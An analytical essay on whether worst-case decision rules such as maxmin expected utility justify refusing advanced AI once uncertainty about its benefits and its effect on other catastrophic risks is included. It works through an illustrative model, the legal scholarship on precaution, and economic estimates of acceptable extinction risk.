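# Worst-case decisions about AI when its benefits and its effects on other risks are also uncertain

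## Worst-case reasoning when only the catastrophe risk is uncertain

Worst-case decision rules are methods for choosing between options when the evidence does not settle how probable the outcomes are. Someone who follows such a rule evaluates each option under the least favourable assumptions the evidence allows, then picks the one that does best. Statisticians and economists have worked on formal versions since the mid-twentieth century. The precautionary principle in environmental and health regulation is a similar but less formal idea.

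Advanced AI seems an obvious case for a worst-case rule. Many researchers think it could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, nobody can say precisely how probable that is, and governments and companies still have to decide which systems to allow. If the decision-maker treats only the chance of an AI catastrophe as uncertain, a worst-case rule usually leads to refusal. But AI's benefits are also uncertain, and so is its effect on other catastrophes such as pandemics and wars, which it might prevent or make more likely. It is harder to say whether refusal is still justified when those uncertainties are included. This section starts with the simpler case, which leaves them out.

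### Known odds and ambiguity

The chance of red on a roulette wheel can be calculated from the wheel's layout, but for the chance that a new technology ends in disaster, the evidence supports at best a range of probabilities. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "bounded uncertainty" in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), and gives as one example a catastrophic harm whose probability is known only to be above 1% and below 10%.

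The classic illustration is a pair of urns from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Each urn holds 100 balls, each red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A player picks an urn and a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer urn A. No single probability can account for this. Preferring red from A to red from B implies that the chance of red in B is below one half, and the same reasoning puts the chance of black in B below one half, but the two chances have to add up to one. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms rule out such choices, made them himself when Ellsberg presented him with the bets.

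The risk of an AI catastrophe is much more like urn B than urn A. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to one version of the question and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

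Part of the spread in estimates comes from uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures but doesn't know how fast AI will progress is left with a fivefold range. Some estimates give only a lower bound. A top researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

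Agreement doesn't always mean better evidence, either. When Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range. Kauk suggests that the models are probably repeating what people have already written, including published polls, in which case their agreement adds very little evidence.

More research may not shrink the range soon, either. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, describe a similar problem with climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They plot about twenty estimates of its probability distribution, which disagree. Much of the disagreement is in the upper tail, which matters most to a worst-case reasoner. Pooling the estimates would take strong subjective judgements, because the underlying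 models share data and are not independent. An experiment to decide between the models would require a second Earth. Climate scientists can at least check their models against the historical temperature record, whereas there are no past AI catastrophes to check AI risk estimates against.

### Maxmin expected utility

The admissible set consists of all the combinations of probabilities and values that the decision-maker treats as possible. Maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short, is a rule for choosing when that set has more than one member. The decision-maker works out an option's expected value under every member of the set, keeps the lowest figure as the option's score, and chooses the option with the highest score. In symbols, the score of an option f is

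V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is the set of admissible probability distributions, u is the value of an outcome, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. If C has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose that for urn B any share of red from 30% to 70% is admissible. A $100 bet on either colour then has a worst-case expected payoff of $30, against $50 for urn A, and Ellsberg's puzzle goes away.

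One motivation for this rule is that a person with too little information to settle on one probability shouldn't have to make one up. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989) proved that a person's choices satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when the person acts as if applying maxmin to some set of probabilities. Most of the axioms are routine, but those about mixtures depart from standard theory, which requires that someone who prefers f to g keep that preference when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure thing, because mixing uncertain options can be a hedge. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black in urn B wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler also add an axiom of uncertainty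 aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them below either one.

A later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, arrives at maxmin in a different way. It counts choosing an option as "objectively" rational if that option has at least as high an expected value as every alternative under every admissible probability. Often no option passes that test but the decision-maker still has to choose, and maxmin is a way to do so using the same set of probabilities.

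The axioms are compatible with a closed, convex set of any width, so the theorem doesn't help decide which probabilities of an AI catastrophe to include. Maxmin is also more pessimistic than the behaviour that inspired it, because it gives no weight to the best estimate. In Ellsberg's description, people faced with ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, without expecting the worst.

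The most damaging criticism concerns choices made in sequence. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A maxmin chooser prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which has a known two-in-three chance, to a bet on "black or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one in three. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The choice is now between red and black, and a chooser who updates each admissible probability in the usual way switches to black, since the urn may have no red balls in it. Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow, so the announcement can only make the chooser abandon the bet that looked better beforehand. A chooser who foresees this has a reason to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard such behaviour as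 absurd. They suspect that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit that serves them well when an opponent can rig the odds.

This objection is serious for AI, where evidence arrives year by year and the same authorities decide repeatedly. It is much weaker against a single choice between two options, which is the case the rest of the argument starts from. Sunstein's objection that maxmin can give up very large benefits applies even to a single choice.

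### A model of the choice

A small model shows what maxmin implies for AI. All its numbers are invented for illustration. A government can permit an AI system, which means allowing a developer to build or deploy it, or refuse it. A catastrophe is worth 0 and an ordinary future is worth 1. Four quantities then determine what each option is worth:

- **p**, the AI catastrophe risk, is the probability that permitting the system causes a catastrophe.
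- **r**, the background risk, is the probability of a catastrophe from other causes if the government refuses.
- **k**, the offset share, is the fraction of background risk that AI removes. At k = 0.5 AI halves the other risks, and a negative k means that AI makes them worse.
- **b**, the benefit, is the gain from AI if no catastrophe happens, as a fraction of the value of an ordinary future.

If the government refuses, the world avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − r, so refusing is worth 1 − r. If it permits, the world has two hazards to get past. It escapes an AI catastrophe with probability 1 − p. AI has meanwhile changed the background risk from r to (1 − k)r, so the world escapes the other catastrophes with probability 1 − (1 − k)r. A future that gets past both is worth 1 + b. Permitting is therefore worth

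(1 − p)(1 − (1 − k)r)(1 + b).

Multiplying the two escape probabilities treats the hazards as independent, which is a simplification.

The value of permitting falls as p rises, while the value of refusing doesn't involve p at all. The cut-off risk is the p at which the two options are equally good. Setting the two values equal and solving for p gives

cut-off risk = 1 − (1 − r)/[(1 − (1 − k)r)(1 + b)].

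If AI brings no benefit and leaves other risks unchanged (b = k = 0), the fraction equals 1 and the cut-off is zero, so any AI catastrophe risk is too much. A larger benefit or a larger offset share raises the cut-off.

### The one-sided case

Suppose the government treats three of the four quantities as known: r = 5%, k = 0.5 and b = 0.05. The 5% background risk seems reasonable. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. The 5-point difference is only a rough guide to the background risk, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and both forecasts are for a world with AI.

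Refusing is worth 0.95. Permitting is worth (1 − p) × 0.975 × 1.05, or about 1.024 × (1 − p), so permitting is better only if p is below about 7.2%. The cut-off would be 4.8% with the benefit alone and 2.6% with the halving of background risk alone.

| AI catastrophe risk (p) | Value of permitting | Value of refusing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.019 | 0.950 | Permit |
| 5.25% | 0.970 | 0.950 | Permit |
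| 7.2% | 0.950 | 0.950 | Equal |
| 10% | 0.921 | 0.950 | Refuse |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.950 | Refuse |

Suppose the evidence allows any p between 0.5% and 10%. Permitting is worth 1.019 at best and 0.921 at worst, while refusing is worth 0.95 whatever p is, so a government that follows maxmin refuses. A government that used the middle of the range, 5.25%, as its estimate would permit. The two governments have the same evidence and values but treat the top of the range differently.

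The choice of rule matters here only because the range straddles the cut-off. If every admissible p were below 7.2%, permitting would be better whatever the true figure. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. A regulator who cannot assign probabilities within a range can still act if every value in it favours the same choice. That choice can also be refusal. For example, "more than 10%", read as an estimate of p, lies entirely above the cut-off on these invented numbers.

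Widening the range upward can change the maxmin verdict from permitting to refusing, but never the reverse. The value of permitting falls steadily as p rises, so its worst case is at the highest admissible p, and each percentage point added there lowers it by about 0.01. The value of refusing stays at 0.95. With a range of 0.5% to 7%, for example, permitting is worth at least 0.952 and narrowly wins. If the top of the range rises to 8%, the worst case for permitting drops to 0.942 and refusing wins. If the government admits everything up to 70%, the top of the middle 90% of researchers' answers, the worst case is 0.307.

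Research on AI catastrophe risk alone can overturn a maxmin refusal only by ruling out the estimates above 7.2%. Ten new studies that make a very low risk more credible, but don't rule out those high estimates, leave the refusal in place. Changing the bottom of the range makes no difference unless it rises so high that the rule is no longer needed.

That is the standard worst-case argument for restriction, and it is sound if r, k and b are known. But nobody has measured the benefit of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and AI might cut the risk of pandemics and wars by much more than half, or might increase it. Refusing looks safe in the table because its value is the same for every p, but that value is 1 − r, and the background risk r is also uncertain. A government that uses a range for p has no obvious reason to use single numbers for r, k and b.

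If r, k and b are ranges too, the verdict could stay restrictive, with a worst-case reasoner still refusing the system, or it could become permissive. It could also be undecided, if the answer depends on which admissible assumptions, or which of several defensible decision rules, the government adopts.

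## When a worst-case rule may leave benefits out

One possible reason to leave uncertainty about AI's benefit (b) out of a worst-case decision is that the benefit, whatever its size, matters too little to affect the choice. People often reason this way, as when they buckle a seat belt without first estimating how much more comfortable driving would be without one. Philosophers have proposed conditions under which such reasoning is sound, and AI may not meet them.

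### The conditions for ignoring gains

The best-known conditions come from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it, and argues that they would use a rule called maximin. Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcome and makes no use of probabilities. (Maxmin expected utility turns into the same rule if every probability from 0 to 1 is admissible.) Rawls doesn't recommend maximin for decisions in general. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls finds it plausible in situations with three features:

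- The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The condition on gains would let a decision-maker leave benefits out, but it is itself a claim about benefits. The decision-maker doesn't have to know how large the gains will be, only that they would matter little at any size they might realistically reach. This requires an upper limit on the gains, so a benefit that is uncertain because it might be enormous fails the condition.

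In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions. Suppose option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to take B, since an extra $50 is hardly worth that risk. Under Gardiner's principle, society should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that the guaranteed minimum has to be acceptable, and reports that Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

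Gardiner thinks the principle applies to climate change. Stabilising emissions would be expensive, but the world economy could manage the cost, which is small next to the potential damage. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation capture what people find reasonable in such cases better than the principle does.

The political theorist Jon Elster, writing about nuclear power in 1983, proposed a stricter condition. He thought maximin appropriate when the options have equally good best outcomes, because choosing the option with the better worst case then doesn't lower the best possible outcome. In the illustrative model, the best outcome of refusing AI is an ordinary future, worth 1, and the best outcome of permitting it is worth 1 + b. Elster's condition therefore holds only if b is zero. Hardly anyone on either side of the AI debate believes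 that, so the case for leaving out AI's benefits has to rest on Rawls's looser condition.

### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein worries that under these conditions the argument for maximin becomes trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should pay, and they don't need a theory of rational choice to see that. Real policy disputes arise where precaution means giving up a lot. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home day after day, and eliminating the worst cases for AI would, in Sunstein's view, sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Anyone who wants to use maximin in such cases has to drop the condition on gains, and then needs a different argument for the rule.

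Uncertain benefits don't always make a decision hard, though. Sunstein imagines a technology, perhaps some use of AI, that costs $500 million and has benefits somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion, with no way to tell where in that range. Breakeven analysis clearly favors not banning it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Advanced AI looks more like another of Sunstein's cases, in which the costs run from zero to $900 billion, or all the way to human extinction, and the benefits from zero to $900 billion or much more. Breakeven analysis can't settle whether to ban a technology like that, because the two ranges overlap.

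Maximin can also give poor advice when people apply it outside Rawls's conditions. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, and that nobody can put a probability on either. A regulator who follows maximin bans the technology to avoid the $10 million loss. If those were the only two outcomes, allowing the technology would be better on average if the good outcome had more than about a 0.5% chance. Sunstein thinks that a society for which $10 million is no great loss might reasonably choose the option with the best possible outcome instead. Maximin would look much more attractive if lives were at stake in the worst case.

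A regulator has to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much society loses by guarding against it. Sunstein thinks regulators can often answer both questions without probabilities, but they need at least a rough idea of how much better or worse one outcome is than another, not just a ranking. The losses also grow when there are many hazards to guard against. A society that spent heavily to eliminate one potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for hazards that are less severe, but still extremely bad, and have a 90% chance of happening.

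Economists made an older objection to Rawls, that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection where there are truly no probabilities, but allows that it could succeed where the decision-maker knows a range. Under unqualified maximin, someone who knows that a disaster has a probability between 0.02% and 0.05% would still have to eliminate that risk, whatever they had to give up. The objection is much weaker against maxmin expected utility. A government that knew p was at most 0.05% would permit the system, because that is far below the illustrative cut-off of 7.2%.

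Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, when the possible gains don't differ hugely, and when following the rule doesn't cause very large losses. He says regulators should consider best cases too, because a new technology may offer "miracles" that heavy precaution would prevent. He still supports strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, where it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

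That endorsement is a judgement, and Sunstein acknowledges that it doesn't follow from decision theory. It isn't an argument that AI meets the condition on gains. Strong protective measures also include much more than refusing AI, such as thorough safety testing and tight security, which could be expensive and still leave society with most of AI's benefits.

### Legal arguments for and against precaution on AI

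Tokson (2024), a law professor, applies maximin directly to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson is answering commentators who want policymakers to disregard catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. Governments have long acted on risks they could only estimate or guess at, as in climate policy and pandemic planning. Tokson argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and that AI is a prime example. Tokson's evidence includes a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or its equivalent. Grace and colleagues' figures barely support the word "majority", if they do at all, but Tokson's argument doesn't depend on it.

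Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the uncertain benefits it would impede probably outweigh AI's uncertain harms. This is a large concession, because policymakers who make that comparison need some estimate of the benefits and are no longer looking only at the worst case. The concession matters less for the law Tokson had in mind, California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed two weeks later. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. If such requirements block few of AI's benefits, they can meet the condition on gains even if the benefits are vast. Refusing a system altogether, however, gives up all its benefits.

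Other lawyers ground precaution in human rights. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to act on the risk of extinction from AI. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and connect it to the right to life, which requires states to protect people's lives as well as not to take them arbitrarily. The United Nations Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, adopted in 2019, extends that duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if no one dies, and endorses a precautionary approach to environmental degradation and climate change. Druzin and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, which would require states to assess the risks and pass laws to license and supervise AI development, though the article leaves the specific form of regulation open.

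Druzin and colleagues read the law as giving AI's benefits little weight. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a source of the precautionary principle's most influential wording, refers to "cost-effective measures", which they distinguish from cost–benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, and a government can identify it without asking whether the protection is worth the cost.

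But the right to life also gives states reasons to want AI. General Comment 36 lists life-threatening diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis among the threats states should address, and a UNESCO recommendation encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. If a state refused a system that would have prevented many deaths from disease, the people the system would have saved would seem to have a claim under the same right. It would be odd to apply that right only to deaths that AI might cause.

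In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) takes the danger of catastrophe just as seriously but rejects the precautionary principle as indeterminate. Phillips-Robins argues that a principle of avoiding the riskier course is no help when either course could be the riskier one. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or cause it, missile defence might make nuclear war less deadly or set off an escalation, and AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. Phillips-Robins prefers quantified benefit–cost analysis backed by a detailed qualitative case.

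The AI example is weaker than the other two. With pathogen research, either choice could lead to a pandemic, whereas a failure to cure diseases, terrible as it is, leaves humanity roughly where it is now. Someone who faced only that choice could easily apply maximin and would refuse AI. Maximin is indeterminate only if refusing AI could also lead to a comparable catastrophe, such as one that AI would have prevented.

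Phillips-Robins's better argument is that no policy can rule out a pandemic, so the worst outcome is the same under every policy and maximin can't choose between them. The same is true of AI. In the illustrative model, a catastrophe worth 0 can follow refusal as well as permission, so refusal doesn't guarantee the minimum that Rawls's conditions assume. Maxmin expected utility still distinguishes between the options because it accounts for how probable the catastrophe could be under each. A defender of precaution on AI therefore needs that rule and its probabilities to choose an option.

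### Whether AI's gains are small enough to ignore

The argument that AI's gains are small is that the future could be very good without it. A world that avoids catastrophe might support many generations of people living well, and other kinds of research might eventually bring many of the same cures and comforts. If b is 0.05, a catastrophe destroys an ordinary future's entire value of 1, while success adds only 0.05. As in Gardiner's reasoning about the climate, the gains can be huge in absolute terms and still be small compared with what could be lost.

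According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more strongly, as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. On that reading, the size of AI's benefits is irrelevant. But a decision-maker who took this literally would have to avoid even the tiniest chance of such an outcome, whatever that required giving up. Phillips-Robins points out that people accept some risk of death for other things they value, and finds it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad.

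The opposing argument is that life without AI's benefits isn't an acceptable minimum for everyone. Rawls's chooser can ignore further gains because the guaranteed position is already satisfactory, but a patient with an incurable disease or a family without enough to eat is not in that position. Sunstein makes a similar point against Gardiner's climate example. If strict emissions limits raise energy prices and push people into poverty, he argues, nobody can say that regulators should care "very little" about what they give up. The problem is harder for a government than for an individual because a government decides for people who differ in how much they need the gains.

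If AI would improve life for every later generation, a longer future increases the loss from extinction and the gain from AI in the same proportion. Because b is a fraction of an ordinary future's value, the length cancels out and can't settle the disagreement. The answer depends on how much better those lives would be, and for how much of the future.

Even a small benefit can change a worst-case decision when the probability of catastrophe has an upper limit. Suppose, as before, that AI halves a 5% background risk, and that the evidence caps p at 5%. A maxmin government that counts a benefit of 0.05 permits the system, because the worst case for permitting is worth 0.973, against 0.95 for refusing. If it leaves the benefit out, the worst case for permitting falls to 0.926 and it refuses. The benefit matters in this example, though it is small beside extinction, because the chance of losing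 it to an AI catastrophe is at most 5%. Rawls could set small gains aside because the choosers in his argument had no such limits on the probabilities.

A government could conclude that a particular system's benefits are too small to matter, but it would first have to estimate an upper bound on them, which the argument for leaving them out was supposed to make unnecessary. This condition is much easier to meet for safety rules that impose little burden, because the only relevant benefits are those the rules would block. Worst-case reasoning can therefore support such rules without a full estimate of AI's benefits, but it cannot settle whether to refuse a major system outright until someone has examined those benefits.

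The answer can also change with the scope of the decision. The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, considers a long series of AI systems, each slightly more advanced than the last. Any one of them adds very little risk and creates significant value, so a precautionary principle probably favours developing it. But the same principle probably recommends caution about the whole series, because the combined risk is much larger. The principle doesn't determine which scope is correct. A government that decides case by case could therefore approve every step of a programme it would have refused as a whole.

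### Imagined catastrophes and the realism test

Someone convinced that AI's ordinary gains are small still has to explain why a possible catastrophe from AI counts and a possible catastrophe from refusing AI doesn't. The philosopher Neil Manson raised this problem for precautionary principles in general in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain it using what Manson calls the "catastrophe principle", on which the mere possibility that an activity leads to catastrophe justifies precautions against it. They compare this principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But there could also be a God who punishes people for believing out of fear. Similarly, any precaution could itself lead to disaster. For example, refusing an AI system because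 it might wipe out humanity could allow a plague that only that system would have stopped.

Refusing a technology can cause real losses. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, gives the example of drug approval. Long testing protects patients from unsafe medicines but also keeps good medicines from people who need them, so a regulator who must avoid every possible harm can neither approve a drug nor hold it back. Sunstein thinks people miss the harm from delay partly because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and so pay less attention to benefits that never arrive. If that is right, leaving out AI's benefits may often be an oversight rather than a considered position.

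Gardiner's realism test is a good answer to Manson's objection. A decision-maker who considers only credible threats can set aside the vengeful God, and the plague too if there is no evidence that AI would stop it. It is harder to say how much evidence makes a threat credible. Turner and Hartzell note that a very low threshold counts almost every threat as credible, while a high one makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. Phillips-Robins argues that setting the threshold properly requires numbers, and that regulators might then as well do a full benefit–cost analysis. This is not a problem for someone who already works with an admissible set, because ranges of probability are numbers too, and deciding which threats are realistic is part of deciding what goes into the set.

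Whatever the threshold is, a fair assessment applies the same kind of test to harms and benefits. A government that demanded past examples would exclude extinction by AI, which has never happened, but keep better medical diagnosis. One that accepts reasoned extrapolation has to consider more harms and more benefits. Tokson defends extinction estimates by breaking the scenario into steps and finding precedents for each: AI systems already outperform people at some tasks, some have behaved in ways their designers didn't intend, and more capable species have driven less capable ones extinct. A supporter of AI could defend large medical gains the same way, starting from what existing systems can do. A government that accepts such reasoning about harms can't require benefits to meet the standards of a clinical trial.

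Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends an unequal burden of proof, in which the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price suggests that one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, might serve as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. That is about 700,000 times lower than the cut-off in the illustrative model.

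Price gives a good reason to take extinction seriously on limited evidence, but the same reasoning doesn't justify leaving benefits out. By that reasoning, the larger a possible loss is, the less evidence we need to take it seriously, and this applies whichever option causes the loss. If refusing AI could leave humanity exposed to a disaster of similar size, that possibility should also be taken seriously on limited evidence. Smaller benefits can be held to a higher standard of evidence, because a mistake about them does less harm. A government might reasonably ignore a speculative gain in convenience, but ignoring a speculative cure for a disease that kills millions would be much harder to justify.

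Judging harms and benefits by the same standard can still favor caution. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik warns that strongly one-sided burdens of proof can lead to extreme conclusions and prefers to weigh the two symmetrically by their expected value. Tomasik still finds a high degree of caution justified for novel and transformative technologies.

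## Uncertain benefits and the risk they could justify

A government that counts AI's benefits needs a range for b as well as for p. Under maxmin, a wide range for b weakens the case for permitting AI, even though b could turn out to be enormous.

### The guaranteed minimum benefit

Keep the background risk at 5% and the offset share at 0.5, and suppose b could be anything from 0 to 0.5. At the bottom of that range, a successful AI system adds nothing to an ordinary future. At the top it makes the future half as good again. The cut-off risk depends heavily on where in the range b falls:

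| Benefit (b) | Cut-off risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 7.2% |
| 0.083 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 35% |

Maxmin uses the first row. Permitting is worth more the larger b is, whatever the value of p, so its worst case always has b at the bottom of the range. Refusing is worth 1 − r, which doesn't depend on b. The only part of the range that matters to maxmin is therefore the bottom, which is the guaranteed minimum benefit, and raising the top from 0.5 to 50 would not change the decision.

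Uncertainty about b can make the verdict stricter even when p isn't uncertain. If everyone agrees that p is 5% and b is 0.05, the government permits, as before. Suppose new research then shows that b could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The middle of that range is 0.25, five times the old figure, and at that value permitting would be worth 1.158. But the worst case is now b = 0, which is equivalent to ignoring the benefit, so under maxmin the government refuses.

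If p could be as high as 10%, permitting AI requires a guaranteed b of at least about 0.083, the value at which 0.9 × 0.975 × (1 + b) equals 0.95. Evidence that a fairly modest gain is close to certain helps to meet that requirement, but evidence that AI might bring very large gains doesn't.

The minimum b could also be negative, because AI might leave people worse off even without a catastrophe, for example by putting many of them out of work while a few owners collect the gains. With these numbers, a government that considers a b of −0.026 or lower possible would refuse even a system with no catastrophe risk.

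### Economic growth and longer lives

To judge whether 0.083 is a lot to ask, it helps to know what b would be for particular benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works this out for economic growth and longer lives. The AI in Jones's main model raises growth permanently but carries a one-time risk, δ, of killing everyone as soon as society adopts it. Adoption is worthwhile if δ is below

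δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g_AI, m_AI),

where U is the total discounted welfare of everyone who will live, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and m is the share of people who die each year. The subscript 0 marks a world without AI. This is the report's cut-off formula with no background risk, because the ratio of the two welfare totals plays the part of 1/(1 + b). Each of Jones's cut-offs can therefore be turned into a value of b.

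Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. The last parameter is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

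| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near-log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 35% cut-off corresponds to a b of about 0.54, the 4.9% to about 0.05 and the 29% to about 0.41, so the invented range of 0 to 0.5 roughly spans these values.

The results in the second column depend on risk aversion. Unlimited consumption justifies almost any risk with log utility, but not at higher levels of risk aversion, because welfare then has a ceiling. With risk aversion of 2 and Jones's value of life, a year at consumption level c is worth 7 − 1/c, where today's level is 1. A year of life is therefore worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, once future years are discounted, so AI can add only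 about 7.7% of the value of the future through wealth alone. Even guaranteed unlimited consumption would fall slightly short of the 0.083 required for permission when p could be 10%.

That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and increases the discounted total of years lived by a third. Each of those years is worth at least as much as a year today. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both determine how much life there is. With risk aversion of 2 and no extra growth, a guaranteed and permanent cut of about 15% in death rates would be enough to bring b to 0.083.

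Part of this gain comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die, but the result doesn't depend on that growth. In a second example, the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI provides. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cut-off at risk aversion 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI provides only unlimited consumption, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate.

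The size of all these gains depends on how much the world would improve without AI. In Jones's simpler model, where society chooses how long to run a risky AI, there is no growth once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds 2% growth outside the AI period and finds that this weakens the case for accepting risk. In one case the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI is no longer worth running at all.

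### Uncertain facts and contested values

Jones's cut-offs of 35% and 4.9% are for the same AI, with the same growth and the same death rate. They differ because Jones assumes a different value of being richer for each. This is different from the ambiguity in Ellsberg's urn, where the mix of balls is a fact that nobody knows. More research on AI could narrow the range for growth, but it couldn't show how much better a life with ten times the income is.

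Economists estimate risk aversion from how people save, work and insure themselves, and most estimates are above 1. Applying those estimates to human extinction is still a judgement, because people's willingness to accept uneven consumption over their own lives may be a poor guide to how much risk humanity as a whole should take.

A government could put every reasonable level of risk aversion into the admissible set and apply maxmin, but then the values that give AI's benefits the least weight would alone determine the result. With 10% growth and no change in mortality, the highest justifiable risk would be 1.9%, the figure for risk aversion of 3. It seems better to use ranges only for the facts and work out a separate verdict for each set of values. The government would need to choose between those values only if the verdicts differed, and that would be a political choice that more evidence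 on AI wouldn't settle. The choice would divide rich from poor because, as Jones points out, people with very low consumption have more reason to gamble on higher living standards than people who are already comfortable.

The risk a planner would accept can depend heavily on risk aversion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for advanced AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30%, at a discount rate of 3%. With log utility, the planner would accept a risk of about 45%. With risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the figure is 0.28%. (Their text gives this as 0.0028%, but the table has a probability of 0.0028.) With risk aversion of 2, it is about 0.001%. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety, and that a planner who can't eliminate the extinction risk may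 prefer not to build such systems.

Those tiny figures depend heavily on how much people are assumed to consume at the start. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the level needed to survive, and the cut-offs in their table fit a starting point of about 47,000 times that level. With risk aversion of 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the maximum welfare that wealth could give them, and a year of life would be worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. If we keep the rest of their example but use Jones's value of life, the cut-off rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

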